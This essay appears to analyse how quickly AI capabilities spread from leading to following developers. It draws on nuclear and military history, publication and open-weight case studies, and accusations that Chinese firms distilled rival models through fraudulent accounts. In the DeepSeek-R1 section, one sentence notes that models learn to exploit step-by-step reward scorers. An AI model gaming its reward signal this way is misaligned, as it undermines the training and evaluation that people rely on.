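Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles but did not account for Stalin's ability to overcome them by stripping factories from Eastern Europe and diverting resources from civilian industry. The Kirkus review of Holloway's book mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners working in the uranium mines and elsewhere. Many forecasters also failed to specify what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a reactor, a test or a stockpile, and people who gave that estimate in 1945 were still giving it in 1948.

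### The hydrogen bomb

In a two-stage hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had the idea in the United States in the spring of 1951. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* dates the equivalent Soviet idea to early 1954. The two countries' first tests of the design were also about three years apart.

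Fuchs had told the Soviets about early American work on the hydrogen bomb, but that work was wrong. Bethe argued in 1952 that any programme based on it must have failed too. Russian records opened in the 1990s support his argument. They show that Soviet scientists pursued a version of Teller's original design until early 1954 without producing a practical bomb. Fuchs had also passed on the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, but neither side yet understood its importance. Holloway also finds no evidence that Soviet designers learned anything useful from the American test of 1952.

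The Soviet lag behind the United States was a year shorter for the hydrogen bomb, which Soviet scientists largely had to invent, than for the atomic bomb, which they copied. By the early 1950s they had reactors, laboratories and several years of practice, all of which they had lacked in 1945. Their research still wasn't fully independent, because news from America repeatedly made it more urgent, and a leader can hurry a follower in this way even when the leader's secrets are no help.

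### Why some weapons spread faster

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Horowitz expects reorganisation to be hardest for old organisations that define their job narrowly and are reluctant to experiment.

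To adopt aircraft carriers, a navy has to buy expensive ships and aircraft and learn to run an airfield at sea. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and China commissioned its first carrier in 2012. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet it spread mostly among newer militant groups, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had settled ways of fighting, largely avoided it. The atomic bomb was extremely expensive but required little reorganisation at first, since air forces already had bombers, so a state willing to pay could build one.

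The theory's weakness is that "organisational capital", Horowitz's name for the ability to change, is hard to measure in advance. An observer can too easily conclude that an army must have had plenty of it simply because the army adopted something new.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put more weight on tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on interviews with American bomb designers, who described a craft learned from older colleagues and by comparing predictions with test results. Computer simulations helped, but designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that countries with plans, or even veterans of Los Alamos, still took years to build a bomb. They argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world might partly "uninvent"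 nuclear weapons, in the sense that a new generation would have to work out much of the craft again.

Something similar later happened to the Americans on a small scale. When the United States began refurbishing some old warheads in the 2000s, it had trouble making a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the people who had made the material were gone.

Some evidence points the other way. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. But nobody built the bomb, so the experiment tested only the design work. The Soviet case is also inconclusive, because either a shortage of uranium or a shortage of know-how could explain the four-year delay. Ordinary engineers face a lack of know-how on a smaller scale.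 Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observes that much of what engineers need to know is too specialised to have been published, so they must redevelop it or ask somebody who knows.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that the growing complexity of weapons has destroyed the advantage economists used to think latecomers got from skipping the leader's mistakes. They think the advantage was real when weapons were simple enough for any industrial country to make. A modern fighter has so many parts working near their physical limits that a small change in one causes trouble in others, and only teams with experience of such problems know how to fix them. By their count, the American F-4 of 1958 had about a thousand lines of software, whereas the F-35 has more than five million. Imperial Germany could match a dreadnought within three years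 because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the skills it needed. China, they say, struggled to match the F-22 despite having far more help from espionage.

Jet engines are the best evidence for this view. The Republic of Agora (2026) describes decades-long American leads in precision technologies of this kind and notes that China still has no certified commercial jet engine in flight, though its government has made this a priority for years.

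Critics, including Horowitz, have questioned how far the argument extends beyond such aircraft. The F-22 is among the hardest things to copy, and a rival may not need an equal. China has built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that entered American service, and it has put great effort into missiles that threaten air bases and aircraft carriers. A rival that only wants to cancel the leader's advantage can use a good counter, which may arrive many years before a faithful copy. Whether the J-20 counts as a successful copy also depends on how closely it must match the F-22, much as the length of an AI lag depends on how closely the follower must match the leader.

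### How well the comparison fits AI

A trained model is much easier to copy than any of these weapons. The Soviet Union had the plan of the plutonium bomb but still had to build an industry to produce it, and Tupolev had a B-29 but still had to build another. A thief who copies a model's weights already has the complete model, so the imitation time for that model falls from years to however long it takes to set up the chips. But a follower that relies on stolen weights would not learn from them how to train the next model.

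Chips are much more like the physical weapons. As with uranium, a follower can know exactly what to do and lack the material to do it. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, while advanced chips have to be manufactured. The jet engine is a better parallel, because making one also takes precision machinery, specialised suppliers and years of practice on the production line. If compute limits followers more than methods do, the slow cases in the military record are more relevant than the fast ones.

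The leading AI model also keeps changing. The Soviet Union needed only to copy a fixed 1945 design. If an AI follower takes seven months to match a model, OpenAI and Anthropic will have released about four newer ones between them by then. Measured in versions of the product, Chinese AI companies are further behind than the Soviet bomb-makers were in 1949, when the Americans had only begun to improve on their wartime designs. This comparison is rough, since most releases are small steps, but it shows why a lag in months can't be judged directly against a lag in years.

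This history also leaves open whether an AI lead will shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that commanding leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery, which emigrating artisans helped to carry abroad, and America's in semiconductors. But it suggests that AI could be an exception, because models that speed up AI research, or profits that pay for more chips, might help a leader keep extending its lead. In 40 to 60 per cent of its 4,000 simulated races, the leader ended with a hundred times the follower's income and was still pulling away. Those percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions that went into the simulation, so they are not a forecast. The underlying point is still sound, because AI models, unlike atomic bombs, can help to build their successors.

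The theories of Horowitz and of Gilli and Gilli suggest different conclusions about how quickly AI will spread. Training a frontier model is very expensive, which should keep the number of followers small, but a huge civilian industry shares the cost. Reorganising an army or a ministry around AI may take years, while an individual can start using a downloaded model the same day. Complexity seems to protect a model from copying less than it protects a fighter aircraft, partly because software engineers can try a change, see whether it worked and undo it within hours. Followers can also ask an AI model engineering questions, which Tupolev could not do when copying the B-29.

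The record suggests that a determined industrial state takes about two to five years to match a major weapon when it already has most of the skills, and ten to more than thirty years when it must first master a difficult kind of manufacturing. The AI lag is well below both ranges, and closer to what Mansfield's figures suggest for competing firms that learn of each other's projects while the work is still under way.

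### The missing failures

Famous cases are a biased sample because failed attempts to copy a technology seldom become famous. Germany tried and failed to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. All four launches of the Soviet Moon rocket failed, and no other country has landed people on the Moon in the 57 years since the United States first did. A list of how many years each copy took leaves out such attempts, so its average understates how long copying takes. Four of the six cases in the table above also come from one rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union, a dictatorship that could spend almost without limit on whatever it chose.

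Historical accounts can also make copying look slower than it was. Armies copy small improvements in tactics and equipment all the time, often within months, but few historians write books about them.

Mansfield's study of 48 products avoids much of this problem. He and his colleagues chose recent products more or less at random, instead of starting from well-known imitations. For the 14 that had no imitator yet, they used the innovators' own estimates of what copying would take.

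## Spread through published research, open models and moving researchers

The manufacturers in Mansfield's survey could expect rivals to hear of a new project within 12 to 18 months. AI developers usually announce their own results, so followers can start work the same day. Followers can therefore learn a great deal from a leader without stealing anything.

### How an idea reaches a follower

When a laboratory finds a better way to train models, a follower that wants the same result has to believe that it is achievable, work out the method, get the method running on its own computers and pay for a full training run. A public product is enough to show that the result is achievable, and a few remarks from the company may narrow the search for the method. A paper describes the method more or less completely, and released code saves much of the engineering. Released weights make the training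 run unnecessary. A researcher who moves to the follower brings the method and the tacit knowledge that goes with it.

Even a vague hint can save a follower a lot of time. Suppose a follower has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. It will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. If the leader's announcement rules out all but three, the average falls to two months.

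### AlphaFold 2

In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won a blind contest in predicting protein shapes by a wide margin, with a model called AlphaFold 2. It outlined the design at the contest's conference but did not yet publish the method or the code. A group at the University of Washington, whose method had come second, tried to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five features of AlphaFold 2's design that DeepMind had described. For example, they knew that it passed information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts, and that a final stage adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. They did not know how DeepMind had connected these pieces, so they tried many arrangements. The best one differed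 from DeepMind's by working on the sequence, the distances and the positions all at once.

By 15 May 2021 their model, RoseTTAFold, was running in a continuous public test, where it beat every other server over the next five weeks. It still scored lower than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), reads the scores off a chart as about 80 out of 100 for RoseTTAFold and 90 for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that the Washington group used roughly half as much compute. On 15 July, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper was published, DeepMind published the full method and code for AlphaFold 2, so a laboratory that had waited could then have the better model for free.

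### GPT-3

GPT-3's followers had much more information to work from, since OpenAI published a long paper about the model in May 2020. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022 for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper.

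Cottier found that methods and data held followers back very little. The main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. He thought a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights. OpenAI had also withheld its software for splitting the training across many chips, but the chip company NVIDIA wrote similar software and released it for free, and Meta used it. The final training run cost Meta about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI, partly because chips had improved by then. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which other developers release tools, data and smaller models that gradually fill in whatever the leader left out.

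### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. It also reported that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not explain how it had set up the training, and it hid the model's raw chains of thought, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

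Ten weeks later DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article, it was comparable to OpenAI's preview on several mathematics benchmarks. The full model, R1, came out on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement. It solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with the 74.4 per cent OpenAI had reported for o1. It scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 per cent against 77.3.

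DeepSeek already had a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, which it had published before o1 existed, but it still had to find out what to reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two approaches that failed. The researchers tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and models learn to exploit such a scorer. They also tried the kind of tree search that DeepMind had used to play Go, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game.

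A simpler method worked. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checks little more than the final answers. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

A = (r − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

Here r is the attempt's reward. If four of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the correct ones score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training therefore makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, an early version's score on the mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

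R1 thus came partly from DeepSeek's own research and partly from diffusion. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a large investment, and DeepSeek worked out the recipe. DeepSeek may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages in its training data contained answers those models had generated. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), the researcher Nathan Lambert took the episode as confirmation that "new technical recipes normally aren't moats".

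Better-equipped followers may have been much faster. Epoch AI repeats a second-hand report that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so four months understates how far behind DeepSeek was.

### When the leader hides the method

In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code. The model also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, and DeepMind released the code for academic use six months after publication.

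ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had an open model patterned on AlphaFold 3 by January 2025. It did not release Protenix-v1, which it describes as the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 under equal conditions, until February 2026, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). Gaps in the published description of AlphaFold 3 caused some of the difficulty in matching it. The team behind OpenFold3, another open version, did its best to replicate the original but still ended up with differences, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

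In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger model, IsoDDE. It published a 27-page report on the model's results but disclosed almost nothing about how it worked. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, complained in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* that "we know nothing of the details".

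Five months later a group called the OpenDDE Project reported "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). It had built on Protenix-v1 and OpenFold3 and made the central part of the network three times as wide. The claim is somewhat overstated, because the group's model still trails IsoDDE on antibodies in its own chart and does not yet predict how strongly a drug binds to its target, which IsoDDE does.

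| Leader's model | What the leader had disclosed | Follower | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold (near match) | 7 |
| GPT-3 | Detailed paper | Gopher | 7 |
| GPT-3 | Detailed paper | OPT-175B | 23 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Paper, with code after six months | Protenix-v1 | 21 |
| o1 | General approach and results | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| IsoDDE | Results only | OpenDDE (partial match) | 5 |

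In these cases, the amount of detail published doesn't predict how quickly followers caught up. Meta had a detailed paper and took 23 months, while DeepSeek had a blog post and took four. How well equipped the follower already was and how soon it started seem to matter more. Cottier estimates that Meta's OPT project lasted only 78 days, including 33 days of training, so for most of the 23 months Meta was not building the model. Six cases can't show that secrecy is useless, though, especially as laboratories seldom write papers about failed attempts.

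### What it is worth to know that something is possible

In 2020, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3, but were not convinced it would be so useful. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both laboratories' work by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. If that is right, DeepMind's Gopher would have taken about 13 months without that knowledge, rather than seven.

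The evidence behind the estimate is thin. The DeepMind researcher Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that work on larger language models had begun before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The biggest wave of excitement also came after the paper, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran one in May 1954, and others soon followed. John Landy beat Bannister's time 46 days later, but he had already run several miles in about 4:02, so he may not have needed Bannister's example. Some of the laboratories that produced reasoning models within months of o1 may likewise have been close to building one already.

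A leading developer can show every rival that a capability is within reach without releasing anything. Anthropic did this when it announced what Mythos Preview could do but kept the model from the public. To avoid this, a developer has to hide that the model exists, and rumours make that difficult even for a few months.

### Open weights

Open-weight release is the fastest channel, because a follower has the whole model as soon as the download finishes. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's reasoning training, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times without paying for any of that training.

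DeepSeek also published the recipe, its failures and smaller models distilled from R1. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, says the company "basically showed its hand". But the original release left out the problems used in training, which Lambert considered a crucial part of the recipe.

Alibaba's Qwen is now the largest family of open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models that others had derived from Qwen by March. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) put the figure at over 300,000 by August. Qwen also had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Automated systems account for many downloads,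 so download counts are a loose measure of use.

Open weights alone can't bring a developer to the frontier while the leaders keep their best models closed. A start-up that downloads the best open model starts about four months behind, no matter how far behind it was before. Open release therefore does more to increase the number of developers close to the leader than to narrow the gap between the leader and the best follower. It also can't be undone, because nobody can take a model back from the people who have downloaded it.

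### Leaders publish less, and followers publish more

OpenAI described GPT-3's size, design and training data in 2020. It disclosed none of these for GPT-4 three years later, and it even hid o1's reasoning. Luong explains that American companies guard their training know-how and choice of data as trade secrets because their advantage depends on them.

Delaying publication is a milder form of secrecy. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to postpone wide access to powerful models. He thinks both delays slowed followers significantly but did not estimate by how much.

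Meta was the main exception among the large American companies. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing for open models. By April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and to offer open versions "eventually".

Chinese companies have also wavered, but mostly toward openness. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1 appeared. Alibaba had kept its best models closed since mid-2024, which looked like the start of a wider retreat from openness. Then in August 2026 it announced that it would release the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) reported that Chinese firms were pressing ahead with open-source tools in September, while American executives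 were debating whether to slow down. The leading open model in early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also Chinese.

Chinese companies had not generally turned to closed models by the end of 2026. That could change quickly, because a company gains more from the free publicity and outside improvements that open release brings when it trails than when it leads.

### Researchers who move

Governments were trying to stop skilled people from leaving long before computers existed. From 1718 Britain punished anyone who recruited its artisans to work abroad, and it later banned exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, after an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. He took no drawings. Merchants in Rhode Island had already bought copies of such machines but could not get them to work properly. With Slater's help they were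 spinning cotton by December 1790, 13 months after he arrived and 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. Parliament repealed the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824. The ban did not stop Slater, but nobody knows how many other people it kept in Britain.

The modern equivalent is the non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a rival for some time after leaving. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, has refused to enforce these agreements since 1872. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. The economists Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that Michigan's inventors then changed employers about 8 per cent less often than they otherwise would have. Non-competes seem to slow the movement of know-how without stopping it. A short delay could still matter in AI.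 Google DeepMind has reportedly made some staff in Britain wait a year, which is longer than most current estimates of the lag.

Anthropic is the clearest case of know-how moving with people. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including several who had built GPT-3. One informal guess is that it matched GPT-3 internally within about six months, well before Meta did. Its founders didn't have to rediscover anything, and they could legally use what they already knew, though taking files would have been theft.

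Higher pay draws researchers to the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some senior researchers do go back, such as Wu Yonghui, whom ByteDance hired from Google in 2025 to lead research on its models.

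In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Returning researchers therefore do not explain DeepSeek's success. China can now train many of its own experts, so American visa rules and hiring have only limited influence on how many it has.

### Do these spillovers favour followers?

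A spillover is a benefit that one firm gets from another's research without paying for it. Epoch AI argues that spillovers help followers less than people suppose. In its analysis, the typical follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If both adopt a technique that doubles what they get from each chip, the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Spillovers would narrow the gap only if they helped the follower more than the leader.

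Epoch doubts that published research, open models and moving researchers help followers enough for them to catch up. Leaders also read academic papers and can copy anything in an open model. Researchers move from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but also from universities to the large companies. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept working. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get their methods free from the leaders.

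Ideas can flow "both ways" without helping leaders and followers "roughly equally". Epoch also says that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most compute. If a leader discovers eight useful methods and a follower discovers two, sharing all ten gives the follower eight new methods and the leader only two, so spillovers favour the follower.

Published research, open models and moving researchers can help a follower make up for worse methods, but not for having fewer chips. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips and, because its methods are worse, gets a third as much from each. Its effective compute is a thirtieth of the leader's. Copying every method would raise that to a tenth but no further, so Epoch's argument holds on this point.

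R1 is the best counterexample. Epoch's researchers estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train it. OpenAI may have used ten times as many for o1, though that is a very rough guess, and R1 still matched o1 in mathematics within months. Epoch treats reasoning models as an exception because the new method brought an unusually large gain. But such methods are also the most likely to give a developer a real lead, and this one spread in four months.

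Leaders now reveal less about their methods than they did then, while Chinese followers publish theirs, so a growing share of published ideas probably passes from followers to leaders.

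## Spread through training on a rival model's outputs

OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning and most of its training method secret, but anyone with an account could ask o1 questions and save the answers. A rival can train its own model on such answers, a practice called distillation, so followers can gain capability even when the leader publishes nothing.

### Teachers and students

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. To distil a skill such as repairing software, a developer sends the teacher many prompts that require the skill, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. It is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on problems by itself.

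Distillation originally meant something more demanding. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and for each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 95 per cent, Sydney 4 per cent and everything else 1 per cent. In the original method, the student learns to match all of these probabilities by minimising

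L = −Σ p(w) · ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word "Canberra". A student trained on text alone minimises −ln q(w) for the one token that the teacher happened to write. Averaged over many samples the two quantities are equal, so a follower can partly make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text. Epoch AI considers the looser use of the word inaccurate, but it is the one that governments and companies have adopted.

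Followers also use strong models for tasks besides writing answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how a rival's model can generate practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. People often count grading as distillation too, although a student that learns from graded attempts isn't imitating the teacher.

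### What DeepSeek's students learned

DeepSeek ran the best-documented experiment with its own models. In January 2025 it released six small models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. It did no reinforcement learning on them. Epoch AI collected the scores of R1 and four of the students:

| Model | Weights used per token | Mathematics contest | Easier mathematics test | Graduate-level science |
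|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on the contest. The smallest did well on the easier mathematics test, but its science score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

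DeepSeek also found that its small distilled models outperformed the small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training the students by ordinary fine-tuning on R1's samples. A rival could therefore have done the same with text alone, as long as the text included R1's reasoning. Epoch AI assumed instead that the students had learned from R1's full probabilities, which no outsider could get from a closed model.

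### How much compute it saves

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power distillation saves. On the science questions, DeepSeek's distilled models matched ordinary models that had used several times as much compute in the first stage of training. On the easier mathematics test, the saving was a hundredfold or more. The large gap between these results suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

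Broader comparisons showed smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as much training text, though distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56 per cent of the time. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but probably not ten-fold.

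Reducing the compute needed several-fold would still matter a great deal to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If distillation let the follower get four times as much from each chip, it would do about as well as a developer that had four-tenths of the leader's compute and didn't distill. Published methods help both sides, but distilling from a stronger model helps only the follower, because the leader can learn only from its own models.

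### What the student can't copy

A small model can hold only part of the knowledge in a large one. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Students also tend to be good at whatever their developers chose to distil and weaker at other things. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that depend on remembering many facts.

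Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation. A student that averages one mistake per hundred steps will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it ends up in situations that the teacher's answers may not cover, because the teacher didn't make that mistake. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, whom Epoch cites, says that reasoning in many settings typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs practice environments and a lot of compute of its own.

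Imitation doesn't take a student model far past its teacher. If the teacher solves 60 per cent of some problems, a developer can train the student on only the correct solutions, and the student may then do slightly better than the teacher's average attempt. But the teacher can't supply solutions to problems it never solves. To go further, the follower has to let the student practise, with a program or another model checking the results, and the follower has to do most of that research itself.

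### Accusations against Chinese companies

Most frontier developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting round these rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within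 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
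| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

These figures don't show how much training data each company obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used Claude mainly to clean reasoning it had already collected. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with them.

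According to CNAS, Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained by distillation had needed only about 4 billion. At roughly 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's share would have been about 130 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's share would have been 1.5 billion, too little to explain much of its progress, though the July figure for DeepSeek is far more serious.

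Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect OpenAI models' outputs and found ways around the company's access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not say who was behind it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September.

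The US government has gone further than the companies. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also said DeepSeek had used distilled data to train R1, which would make its claims about cheap training misleading, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). DeepSeek has acknowledged only that it accidentally picked up some of OpenAI's answers from web pages.

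### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers replied that he had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

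Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. That was long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a nearly finished model, but Fable 5 can't have contributed to the earlier and more expensive stages of training. Anthropic said in September that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable-class model. The only case in which it mentioned Fable as a target was Zhipu's, and it said that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to the weaker Opus models. Moonshot may well have used Claude to improve K3, but the public evidence for the more specific charge about Fable 5 is thin. The American agencies repeated that charge in September and may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

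### Chinese replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, the Chinese government rejected the charge against Moonshot and insisted that China's AI progress was its own, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The day after the American agencies named the six developers, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

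No court has settled the matter. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies prefer lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

### What Chinese documents show

The exchange counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Its detailed attribution methods make the accusations credible but don't prove them.

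Reuters looked for evidence on the Chinese side by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. AsiaOne carried the story as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, having a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

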